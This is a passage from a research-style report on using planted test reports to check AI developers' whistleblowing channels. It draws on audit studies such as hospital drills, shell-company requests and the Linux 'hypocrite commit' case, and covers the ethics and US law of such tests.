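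The community health centres had even more warning. They chose between a flu story and a measles story in advance, and most received $1,000 for emergency supplies. Ali and Williams compared results for 13 networks of clinics that took part more than once between April 2015 and December 2016, and found no significant change in how quickly or how well they screened and isolated patients. Across all the clinics, the share of actors who got a mask from the first person they met rose from 47 to 75 percent, but flu stories also became more common in later rounds, and staff gave masks to flu patients more readily than to measles patients. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. The organisers also usually picked a different clinic in each network for the next round, so many of the staff tested in later rounds may not have been through a drill before.

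Requiring agreement can also distort results, because institutions choose whether to take part. This hardly mattered in 2015, when 49 of 50 hospitals did. NYC Health + Hospitals (2026) describes the newer programme as free and voluntary, and nobody knows how many facilities ignored an invitation. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so if the two with the worst reporting channels refused a test, the published results would make the industry look much better than it is.

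For these reasons, a failure in an agreed test is stronger evidence than a success. A developer that loses a serious planted concern after its managers have agreed to a test would probably lose a real one too, whereas a planted concern might get through because the managers told their staff to be especially careful that month. Houston reduces this risk by testing continuously. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) records about 360 blind tests submitted during 2025, ten years after the programme began, and analysts would find it hard to stay especially careful for that long. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, which a large AI developer could easily afford.

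## Changing one detail at a time: shell-company requests and anonymous reports

The hospital drills in New York could not show whether asking about travel made staff more likely to isolate the actor. To find out whether a detail changes how an institution responds, researchers have to vary that detail themselves and assign it to cases at random. A worldwide experiment did this with firms that set up companies for other people.

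### Asking for a company that nobody can trace

A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can hold a bank account or own a house. Many are legitimate, though criminals can use one to hide money if nobody can identify its owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore expects firms that sell shell companies to check who their customers are.

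In a project called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested in 2010 and 2011 whether firms did so. *Brief 14*, Zimmerman's summary for the research consortium EGAP, reports 7,456 e-mails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. The researchers' own later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), gives a slightly lower total of 7,146 e-mails.

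The researchers found the firms through Google searches, because many countries keep no register of them. They e-mailed the firms as 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each e-mail asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. If a firm did not answer within about a week, they wrote again. They waited at least three months before approaching the same firm under a different identity.

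In the basic version, the consultant came from a wealthy country with little corruption. Other versions changed or added something:

- corruption: the consultant comes from a corrupt country and works in government procurement
- terrorism: he is a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and works for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia
- rules: he mentions that FATF requires identification
- penalties: he also mentions possible legal penalties
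- premium: he offers to pay more for confidentiality

The researchers randomly assigned each firm one version of the e-mail. Firms that were short of staff, or that never answered foreigners, were equally likely to get any version. With hundreds of firms in each group, such differences roughly balance out, so a gap in the replies that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the e-mails. Matched-pair studies instead present both versions to the same landlord or employer.

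The researchers sorted the results into five outcomes. A firm complied fully if it asked for certified photo identification and partly if it accepted an ordinary copy. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for any identification. The other two outcomes were refusal and no reply. The table, based on Zimmerman's figures, covers the main versions of the request sent to firms in the international sample.

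| Version | E-mails | No identification needed | Ordinary copy | Certified copy | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Rules | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
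| Premium | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

### What the details changed

FATF tells firms to check riskier customers more carefully. But the firms offered the apparently corrupt consultant an untraceable company about as often as they offered one to the basic customer, and they were somewhat less likely to ask him for certified identification. Mentioning the rules made no significant difference, so ignorance of them was probably not the main problem. When offered extra money, firms were no more likely to offer an untraceable company, but they were less likely to ask for certified identification.

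The terrorism results are harder to interpret. Zimmerman says that this version led to better compliance, whereas Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, say that it lowered compliance. They measure compliance differently. Firms offered this consultant untraceable companies less often, but they also asked him for certified identification less often, mainly because more of them did not reply.

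Comparing only the firms that replied loses the protection of random assignment, because firms willing to answer a suspicious e-mail may differ from those that answered an ordinary one. Among the firms that replied, 34 percent asked the basic customer for certified identification and 37 percent asked the terrorism-risk customer. This looks like slightly greater care, but it may reflect which firms chose to reply. For the same reason, researchers at an AI developer should count every planted case they sent, including those that nobody answered.

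Firms that didn't reply may have been suspicious, or they may just have had too much e-mail. To find out, the researchers sent these firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that as well, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Random assignment showed that some of it was still a reaction to the e-mail's content, since non-response was 13 percentage points higher for the terrorism version than for the basic one.

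The corruption and terrorism versions each changed more than one detail. A firm that ignored the charity worker may have worried about terrorism, or it may have disliked his nationality. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two details always appeared together.

In the United States, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service in the e-mail cut offers of an untraceable company from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. US firms seldom replied to any version, but more than 40 percent of those that did offered an untraceable company. Only 10 of 3,021 e-mails to them led to a request for certified identification.

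### Rules on paper and differences between countries

Firms in tax havens were the least likely to provide an untraceable company. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them on average to get one, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. This comparison reliably describes how the firms behaved, but it does not show why, because researchers cannot assign firms to countries at random.

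Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, examined 2,161 of these requests and found that citing international law had little effect on firms overall but a marked effect in tax havens. They had registered the comparison between types of country before the experiment, so they did not pick out a chance result afterwards. A detail in a planted report could likewise matter at one AI developer and not at another, and an average across companies would hide this.

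Allred and colleagues also compared the firms' behaviour with the grades that FATF had given each country's laws. Grades on the rule about company ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation in compliance, and grades on two related rules explained almost none. The 2022 paper used a broader index of national laws, which explained about 17 percent of the variation between countries. The published scores for AI companies' whistleblowing policies have the same weakness as the FATF grades, since they rate written rules rather than behaviour.

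A decade of new rules on company ownership does not seem to have helped. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10 percent of approaches led to an offer of an untraceable company, up from 8.7 percent in the first experiment, and requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues warn that the list of firms had changed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

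In a related experiment, described in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked banks to open accounts for shell companies. The banks barely distinguished between risky and innocuous customers, or between large and small sums of money. They may have been following routines without weighing the danger or the profit.

### The retracted study of anonymous reports

An obvious detail to vary when testing a reporting channel is whether the sender gives a name. A well-publicised experiment seemed to show that this mattered. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) described giving 83 experienced company audit committee members an accusation that executives had falsified financial reports. Some directors read that it had come through an anonymous channel and others that it had not, and it posed either a high or a low threat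 to the director's own reputation. They reported that directors found the anonymous accusation less credible and would put fewer resources into investigating it.

The journal retracted the paper in 2015 at Rose's request. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton had also generated the data for this paper, and when asked, he provided nothing to support them.

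The notice does not state that Hunton invented these particular data, but nobody can confirm them, so the results should not count as evidence. Readers may still come across the reported results, for example in *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), a press release from UNH, Rose's university at the time.

Even sound data might not have shown how directors act in real cases, because these directors knew they were in an experiment and no real money was at stake when they decided how much to spend on an imaginary investigation. A director who promises a thorough inquiry on a questionnaire might behave differently when the accused executive is a colleague.

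Some other evidence suggests that anonymity reduces credibility. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, found that heads of internal audit considered anonymous reports significantly less credible than named ones. Rose co-wrote this paper too, but Hunton did not. The executives also rated reports of people exploiting serious weaknesses in a company's controls as less credible, yet they allocated more resources to investigating those reports. Asking staff how credible they find a report is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they handle it.

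### Three comparisons at an AI developer

A planted-case test could provide better evidence on anonymity, and the same method would work for other details. But there are too few leading AI developers to compare groups of companies, so researchers would have to randomise the reports within each company.

Sending the same report twice would give the test away. Researchers could instead write pairs of problems that independent experts consider equally dangerous, such as a virus filter that has stopped running and a cyberattack alert that no longer reaches anyone. For each pair, a coin toss would decide which report gets the changed detail. One problem in a pair may be easier to understand, but this should even out over many pairs. However, detecting a small effect from the changed detail could take more pairs than a developer would accept.

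**Anonymous or named sender.** The anonymous and named reports should go through the same web form, or the test will partly compare a hotline with an e-mail address. The named reports need real employees who agree to the use of their names, as police officers do for Houston's mock evidence. Researchers should use several employees, because a famous engineer's report might be taken seriously on reputation alone. The result would be especially useful at a company whose code of conduct discourages anonymous reports, as some codes in Soltes's study did.

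**Quick or slow fix.** Both reports describe the same danger, but in one, restarting a service will fix the fault, and in the other, the repair will delay the new model by four weeks. Only a senior person can delay a release, so the report that calls for a delay should go at least as high as the other. If it stops lower down, or reaches an executive only after the release, staff may be protecting the schedule.

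**Process or senior executive.** In one report, the filter stopped working after a software update. In the other, a vice-president ordered someone to switch it off. This is the hardest comparison to interpret, because an accusation changes the correct route. At OpenAI, for example, it could turn a safety concern into a misconduct report. Researchers should record whether each report reached someone who could act on it and was not accused in it. The accused vice-president should be a custodian who has agreed to the role, so that the invented accusation cannot harm someone unaware of the test.

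Researchers can test all three details in one experiment. If they randomise each detail independently across 24 reports, with half getting each version, every comparison uses all 24. Splitting those reports into three separate experiments would leave only eight for each comparison.

The experiment with banks suggests adding a comparison between a serious danger and a trivial one. Staff should treat a report of a broken virus filter differently from a report of a spelling mistake in a safety document. If they don't, equal treatment of named and anonymous senders means little, because a channel that sent every report to the same queue would also treat them equally and might look fair.

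### When identical reports still mislead

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised audit studies of hiring, partly because live testers differ from one another. Written applications avoid that problem, but another of their objections applies even when the applications are identical on paper. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains this objection and offers a remedy.

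Employers have to guess at whatever a job application leaves out. Suppose their guesses about two groups are the same on average but vary more for one group, and they interview anyone who seems to be above some standard. If the written qualifications are weak, an applicant gets an interview only if the employer's guess is unusually favourable, which happens more often for the group with the wider spread. If the qualifications are strong, an applicant is rejected only if the guess is unusually unfavourable, which also happens more often for that group. Employers could therefore appear to favour either group, depending on how strong the qualifications are, without preferring one.

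The same thing could happen with anonymous reports. An anonymous sender might be the engineer who built the filter or someone who has misunderstood a log file, so staff have less to go on. In Neumark's model, adapted to a reporting channel, the chance that staff escalate a report is

Φ((q + b − c) / s)

where q is how serious the written evidence looks, c is the level at which staff escalate, s is the spread of their guesses, and b is any bonus or penalty for the type of sender. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. In the following invented example, c is 6, and s is 1 for named reports and 2 for anonymous ones.

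| Written evidence | Named | Anonymous, no penalty | Anonymous, penalty of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (q = 4) | 2% | 16% | 7% |
| Strong (q = 8) | 98% | 84% | 69% |

A test that used only strong reports would find apparent bias against anonymous senders even if staff did not penalise anonymity. With only weak reports, staff who did penalise it would seem to favour anonymous senders. Heckman (1998) writes in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can find discrimination where none exists and can disguise it where it does.

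Neumark proposes varying the quality of the applications as well. When guesses are more spread out, better evidence makes less difference to the outcome. In the example, moving from weak to strong evidence raises the value inside the brackets by 4 for named reports but only 2 for anonymous ones. From this ratio, researchers can infer that the spread is twice as wide for anonymous reports, and then work out the penalty.

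This assumes that staff escalate whatever passes a threshold and that their guesses follow a roughly normal distribution. It also assumes that better evidence adds the same amount to how serious a report seems, whoever sends it. An attached log file might violate this last assumption, because staff can check whether a named engineer had access to the logs. The number of customers affected is probably a safer detail to vary. Researchers can partly check the assumption by varying several such details, since each should give about the same ratio.

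Neumark could apply the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because they had sent both stronger and weaker résumés. He estimated that employers' lower valuation of applicants with African-American-sounding names would by itself have produced a callback gap of 5 to 9 percentage points. He attributed the smaller observed gap of 3 points to a wider spread in employers' guesses about these applicants. But the margins of error were large, and he could not rule out that guesses about the other applicants were spread just as widely.

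In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) found only ten studies with the data needed for this correction, although researchers had run more than 80 such experiments since 2000. The findings of the four housing studies held up. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the corrected estimates are less precise.

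Researchers using this method at an AI developer would have to plant some deliberately weak reports. They should exclude these from the reach rate because staff could be right to close them.

Even without the correction, a developer should worry if 98 percent of strong named reports get through but only 84 percent of strong anonymous ones do, because it has promised to deal with serious concerns from both kinds of sender. The correction helps the developer decide what to fix. If staff penalise anonymous senders, the developer needs to change how staff judge reports, but if staff are only unsure what an anonymous sender knows, a hotline that lets them ask the sender questions may be enough.

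## When planted tests harm people: the Linux kernel and privacy-request studies

Soltes and the shell-company researchers sent invented messages to organisations that had not agreed to a test. In 2021 two university teams had to apologise for doing the same. One withdrew a paper that a leading conference had accepted, and the other deleted all the answers it had collected.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

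The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that much of the world's computing relies on. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by e-mailing it to the kernel's maintainers, who review it in public. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would catch a patch that fixed one small bug while deliberately introducing another.

Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they found three real minor bugs and wrote two patches for each, one flawed and one correct. They sent the flawed patches from an e-mail account that hid who they were. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and supply the correct one. They changed fewer than five lines in each patch to limit the reviewers' work. They admitted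 that the study had still wasted maintainers' time and said they could not find a better way to do it.

None of the flawed patches entered the kernel, but it is unclear what the experiment found. IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, later traced five patches to two anonymous accounts. One was a valid fix, which developers accepted, and another was unrelated to the study. The other three were flawed. Developers rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily because of the planted flaws, and three cases are too few to show how often review fails. The conference's programme committee called the paper's description of the experiment ambiguous and in places misleading, and found its main claims unproven.

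### A late ethics ruling

In the United States, a university's institutional review board (IRB) decides whether research on people may go ahead. Wu and Lu did not consult theirs before the experiment, because they thought they were testing a process rather than people.

After the conference accepted the paper, Lu posted its abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and other researchers objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others told the conference in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study could damage relations between academics and open-source developers everywhere. The chairs then asked Wu and Lu to consult the IRB. It ruled that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

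IEEE S&P has since acknowledged that researchers should get such a ruling before they start, and that the IRB had received too little detail about the experiment. The conference's four reviewers scored the paper in the top 5 percent of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed up.

### Honest patches under suspicion

In April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a student in the same research group, sent the kernel developers new patches that looked plainly wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2021), one of the most senior maintainers, concluded that the group was experimenting on the developers again. Pakki protested that a new bug-finding tool had produced the patches and that the accusations bordered on slander. Kroah-Hartman replied that the group had "publicly admitted to sending known-buggy patches", and banned all future contributions from the university.

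Pakki was probably telling the truth. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university described the April patches as superfluous and of poor quality, but sent in good faith. Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was still reasonable, because he had no way to tell a bad patch from a planted one and the group had deceived maintainers before.

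He also proposed undoing the university's earlier contributions. According to the Linux news site LWN, he listed 190 patches that developers could easily remove and another 68 that needed individual attention. Maintainers soon found real fixes on the list, so removing everything would have put old bugs back into the kernel. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that more than 80 developers helped with the review. Kroah-Hartman eventually reversed 37 patches. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that 349 contributions were correct and 39 needed fixing. The review had some benefit for the developers, but three flawed patches had led them to re-examine about 400 others.

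Lu, Wu and Pakki apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) and wrote that they had not asked for permission because maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper because they did not want to benefit from an improper study or leave it as a model for others. They now thought they should have first asked the community's leaders to approve the goals and methods. The health officials in New York and the crime laboratory in Houston had sought much the same kind of approval.

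### Questions that read like legal threats

Earlier that April, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities, were e-mailing websites about privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) let people ask what personal data many organisations hold on them. The researchers wanted to know how websites handle such requests, whether they extend the same rights to people who live elsewhere, and how they check who is asking.

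The team chose websites from a list of popular sites and from data on sites that track visitors. Its software looked for a contact address on each site and estimated how likely the address was to be the right one. If the software was unsure, it sent nothing. If it was fairly confident, it sent a message that described the study. If it was very confident, it sent one or more messages from invented users.

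These users asked only how the site would handle a request for their data if they made one. One version of the message ended by saying that the sender expected a reply "without undue delay and at most within 45 days", and cited the California Civil Code. *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research* is a blog post by someone who ran a hobby website ranked about 350,000th in popularity. The blogger thought the message might come from someone deciding whether to sue, and later concluded that the law had not required a reply.

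Other recipients had similar reactions. In MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the law professor Jeff Kosseff describes a friend who ran a nonprofit and was "terrified", although the CCPA does not cover nonprofits. *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites anecdotal evidence that several recipients consulted outside lawyers. Nobody has published the total cost. Kosseff thought Princeton should reimburse at least the nonprofits and individuals who paid for advice.

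The team stopped sending the e-mails on 15 December 2021. Mayer, its senior researcher, took responsibility and wrote that he was dismayed the e-mails had come across as "security risks or legal threats". The researchers sent follow-up messages telling recipients to disregard the questions, and on 31 December they deleted every response, so the time recipients had spent answering was wasted. One recipient had posted about the e-mails in April, in *“Questions About GDPR Data Access Process” Spam from Virginia* (2021), so some people had waited eight months for an explanation.

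The hobby-site blogger doubted that the answers were useful anyway, because many sites probably wrote a policy only after the e-mail arrived. A message that frightens people measures how they respond to a threat. Researchers could make the same mistake at an AI developer by planting a safety concern that cites California's SB 53 and demands a reply by a deadline. The company might send the concern straight to its lawyers, and the test would then reveal little about how staff handle an ordinary warning.

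### Less harmful ways to ask

Researchers can hide the purpose of a message without causing an outcry. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), researchers warned website owners about a mistake that could expose them to legal liability. Their first two messages did not mention the study, because that might have changed how owners reacted. But the warnings were true and contained no demands or threats, and the researchers later disclosed the study to everyone they had contacted. Four owners asked for their sites to be left out of it.

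Princeton's team also had a more open method. In a message dated 14 December, it introduced the senders as researchers and asked whether the site followed either law (Princeton University, 2021). Some sites would probably have answered a university more carefully than they would a customer, but nobody would have feared a lawsuit from a fictitious French person.

Later studies of the CCPA tried other designs. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023) used real requesters who wanted to know what Android app developers did with their data. Its team spent more than a year considering how to avoid costs and the appearance of a legal threat. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), the lead researcher used their own name when writing to companies that trade in personal data. *Let My Data Go* (2026) again used invented people, but sent each company only two requests, one to delete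 data and one to stop selling it. The requests were short and polite, and companies have to process such requests anyway.

In the Princeton study, the implied threat and the choice of recipients seem to have done more harm than the false names. People who run websites as a hobby have no compliance department. Most of the large companies in Soltes's study had one, and so does an AI developer, so answering a planted report is part of someone's job there.

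If the report gets further, it takes up engineers' time too, and whoever maintains the virus filter may spend days believing that their mistake helped someone make a weapon. Researchers should therefore limit the staff time each case may take and tell those involved the truth soon after that case ends, without waiting for the whole study to finish.

Researchers could avoid deception by following real concerns. Employees about to report a problem could agree to share their messages and the company's replies with researchers. This would take little extra time from the people handling the reports. But the researchers could not choose how serious the problems were, and employees too afraid to report would probably also be too afraid to take part. Planted cases have a clear advantage if researchers need comparable reports or need them at a particular time.

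### When US rules allow research without consent

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule. It applies to federally funded research, and many universities also follow it for other studies. A human subject, under the rule, is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Researchers normally need that person's informed consent. An IRB can waive this requirement if it finds all of the following:

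- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the harm or discomfort people meet in everyday life or routine examinations
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
- if they need identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a form that does not identify people
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare
- where appropriate, researchers will give the subjects relevant information afterwards

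The rule can therefore allow blind tests, but an IRB considers these conditions only if it first decides that the study has human subjects. The boards at Minnesota and Princeton decided that the studies did not, because the studies examined how organisations work. The boards for the three later CCPA studies agreed. The e-mails that frightened bloggers were thus classified the same way as a study in which the lead researcher used their own name.

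The ruling depends on what information researchers collect and about whom, not on whether a message will alarm the person who opens it or how much time and money it will take to answer. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) treats the Minnesota case as a sign that an IRB's decision alone may not be enough. IEEE S&P judged the study against the 2012 Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that also covers people who are not direct subjects. Members of the conference's programme committee disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but had no doubt that the study had violated people's autonomy.

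The ruling made things worse for the University of Minnesota. The kernel developer Ts'o (2021) took it to mean that the university had no internal controls on this kind of behaviour, so he thought banning the whole institution might be the only answer.

Whether a test at an AI developer counts as human-subjects research depends partly on what the researchers record. Researchers who record only whether the company acknowledged a report are probably studying the company. If they record how long each compliance officer held the report, they are collecting information about those officers and would probably need consent or a waiver. A developer that tests its own channel with its own money and staff may not need IRB review.

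The five conditions are a good guide in each case. The first is hard to meet if someone could lose their job over a mistake in the test. The second justifies keeping the test secret from the triage staff, but not from everyone at the company.

Protecting individuals takes more than leaving out their names. Wu and Lu said they were not blaming any maintainer, but the maintainers had replied on a public message board. In their open letter, the researchers said that publishing the flawed patches would reveal who had responded, and that they were seeking those people's consent. A compliance team may have only three members, so if a published report says that one of them closed an urgent case without reading it, colleagues will easily guess who it was. Researchers could avoid this by publishing combined results for each stage.

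### How far the case for secrecy goes

Wu and Lu were right that a warning would have changed the result. Maintainers who expect flawed patches will read every patch more carefully, and a real attacker would not warn them. The crime laboratories that made more errors on disguised samples than on labelled ones showed the same effect. The public also has an interest in knowing how well the kernel's reviewers catch flawed patches, because it relies on them and cannot check their work itself. It relies on AI developers to act on their employees' warnings in the same way.

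IEEE S&P suggested that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced equal or better evidence with much less potential for harm. Such an experiment would have been safer and could have included far more than three patches. But reviewers who know they are in an experiment may be unusually alert, so a simulation cannot fully replace a blind test.

A test can justifiably be kept secret from people who would behave differently if they knew about it, but an independent person or body should still know. René Mayrhofer, who signed the complaint to the conference, took a similar position in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). He would allow research without consent in very limited cases, if asking would defeat the purpose, the public interest is overriding and an independent committee supervises closely. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to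 Computer Science Research* (2025) adds that valuable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify deception, and that bystanders should face little or no harm. The Minnesota study had no independent supervision when the researchers sent the patches, and its design could not have produced much knowledge.

The kernel community has since adopted a stricter rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* require researchers to fully disclose an experiment to each developer involved and get their explicit agreement. Researchers can still send honest fixes, as *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) did for 32 problems it found. But nobody could run a blind test under this rule, and the same rule would have ruled out the hospital drills and Houston's mock evidence.

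Employees are in a somewhat different position from open-source contributors. One LWN reader compared the flawed patches to the fake phishing e-mails his employer sends to staff. Another replied that a senior person has authorised those e-mails and that employees have probably accepted terms of use that cover them. The distinction is sound, but few people can refuse such terms and keep their jobs, so an AI developer's permission should not count as its employees' consent. Staff should at least know that the company runs such tests, as Houston's analysts do.

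The hardest case is a developer that refuses any test. It may be hiding a bad channel, which strengthens the argument for testing it covertly. But outsiders would learn little about escalation from a covert test, and nobody inside could stop it if it disrupted real safety work. Leaving aside liability for misrepresentation, it seems defensible to ask covertly whether the hotline accepts anonymous reports, since answering takes a few minutes, but not to invent an emergency.

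### What happens to real reports afterwards

Mishcon de Reya worried that the Princeton study could weaken the rights it was meant to examine. Many recipients had received advice to ignore the e-mails, and organisations that get used to ignoring deceptive requests may start to ignore genuine ones. This is plausible, but the firm offered no evidence that it had happened.

After the Linux ban, Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to reject submissions from the university's addresses by default. Maintainers had already treated Pakki's honest patches with suspicion, and correct fixes from earlier years were waiting to be removed. All of this resulted from a small experiment eight months earlier. Some of the distrust was deserved, but it also affected many people at the university who had nothing to do with the study.

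The same could happen at an AI developer if staff discovered a test that nobody had told them was possible. They might start treating every anonymous warning as another test. An engineer reporting a real fault in the virus filter would then have to show that they were not a researcher, which is hard without giving a name. Other employees might decide that reporting was not worth the trouble.

A complete list of planted cases, held by someone whom staff trust, would limit this damage. Linderud and Torres-Arias complained in their letter that there was no public record of which patches were malicious, so the kernel's core team found it difficult to assess the harm. If someone at the Linux Foundation had held the list from the start, Kroah-Hartman could have asked whether Pakki's patches were on it. At an AI developer, a custodian could hold the list, but should say whether a report was planted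 only after staff have finished handling it. Otherwise staff could ask about every report as it came in and deal properly only with the real ones.

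## What the law permits

A tester's legal position depends mainly on whether someone entitled to approve the test has done so. Soltes wrote to 250 companies without their permission, so his university had to consider whether one of them might sue. A company that tests its own reporting channel does not face that problem.

### The claim that Harvard's lawyers feared

Soltes went first to Harvard's institutional review board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research because he was writing to firms and not to people. The university's general counsel then reviewed the study separately. One of the lawyers' main worries was a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation, which a company could win if it showed that:

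- someone made a false statement about an important fact, knowing it was false
- they meant the company to act on the statement
- the company did rely on it, and lost something as a result

Soltes tried to avoid each of these. He kept his requests for advice vague partly because of the lawyers, and he added words such as "suppose" so that no message read as an allegation. After some pilot inquiries, he decided that answering companies' follow-up questions would take more of their time and increase the legal risk. He also agreed not to publish any company's name, because an embarrassing reply could harm a company's reputation far more than the work of replying had burdened it.

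His weakest point was probably leaving "employee" selected on some web forms. He thought that because he had also asked to stay anonymous, a company that took him for an employee was making its own assumption. A court might disagree, since submitting a form marked "employee" is arguably a statement that the sender is one. His precautions also did not rule out a loss, because one company replied that it had hired forensic experts.

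A PhD student at the National University of Singapore took fewer precautions in June 2021. Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails* describes the student's anonymous e-mails, which accused employees of insider trading and other serious offences. Carrie Penman of NAVEX estimated that 200 to 300 companies received them. The student later told the companies that the claims had contained too little detail to require an investigation.

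Soltes had also relied on vagueness, but a vague accusation can have the opposite effect. Penman explained that a company that does not know who did something, or when, will often investigate everything. For insider trading, this can mean paying a forensic firm to search employees' trades, and an internal investigation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Whistleblower Hoax* (2021), John Jenkins, who writes about securities law, said he was tempted to answer the student's explanation with an invoice. The university ended the study and promised not to use the data.

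People with something real to report were also disadvantaged. NAVEX's *Misinformation, Misrepresentation and Miscalculations* recounts that the provider suggested that targeted companies consider removing some public access to their web reporting links until the matter was resolved.

Soltes told Compliance Week that an inquiry is very different from a fabricated report. That difference gives some legal protection to a researcher who only makes inquiries, but a test of escalation needs a report. The engineer's message that the virus filter has stopped is a statement of fact, it is meant to make the company act, and a good response to it costs money. If the message were planted without the company's agreement, it could satisfy every part of the claim that Harvard's lawyers feared.

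### What the company's permission covers

The table compares the four kinds of tester who might plant a case at an AI developer.

| Tester | Permission to deceive staff | Access to case files | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Its own | Full | False information reaches a regulator or investors |
| Auditor under contract | From the contract | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor goes beyond the contract |
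| Regulator | Only from the law | By legal demand | The regulator has no power to run the test |
| Outsider or employee acting alone | None | None, apart from files the employee may already open | Misrepresentation, breach of contract or dismissal |

A company that has authorised a test can hardly complain that the test deceived it. The permission should be in writing and come from someone with the authority to give it, such as the general counsel or a board committee, because a safety manager's informal approval might not bind the company. It should name the testers, the channels, the dates and the custodians.

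The company cannot consent to a test on behalf of everyone it affects. If an outside provider runs the hotline, its contract needs to allow invented reports. An executive falsely accused in a planted report could have a defamation claim, which is another reason to accuse only someone who has agreed to it. Staff also keep their rights over recordings and personal data.

An auditor under contract needs the same permission and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. An auditor who found a real danger during the test and reported it to the state could lose the contract. The contract should therefore specify what the auditor may publish and which authorities the auditor may warn without asking the company first.

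California has recently passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems to join a register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office, recommends making independent verification compulsory. That recommendation is not yet law. The announcement is about testing models and does not mention testing whether staff can get a warning to the board.

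### Why whistleblower law does not protect an invented report

Whistleblower laws protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong, but not people who knowingly make false reports. SB 53 sets two standards, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Good faith is enough to use the anonymous internal process, but a covered employee is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or breach is real.

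The Institute for Law & AI criticises the gap between the standard for using the channel, which is sincerity, and the standard for legal protection, which is reasonable cause. An employee could report sincerely but without reasonable cause, and would then have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished them. Someone who writes a planted case meets neither standard. The reporting policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude knowingly false reports.

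In *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch propose protecting contractors, former employees and outside evaluators. They would still protect only disclosures that a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe.

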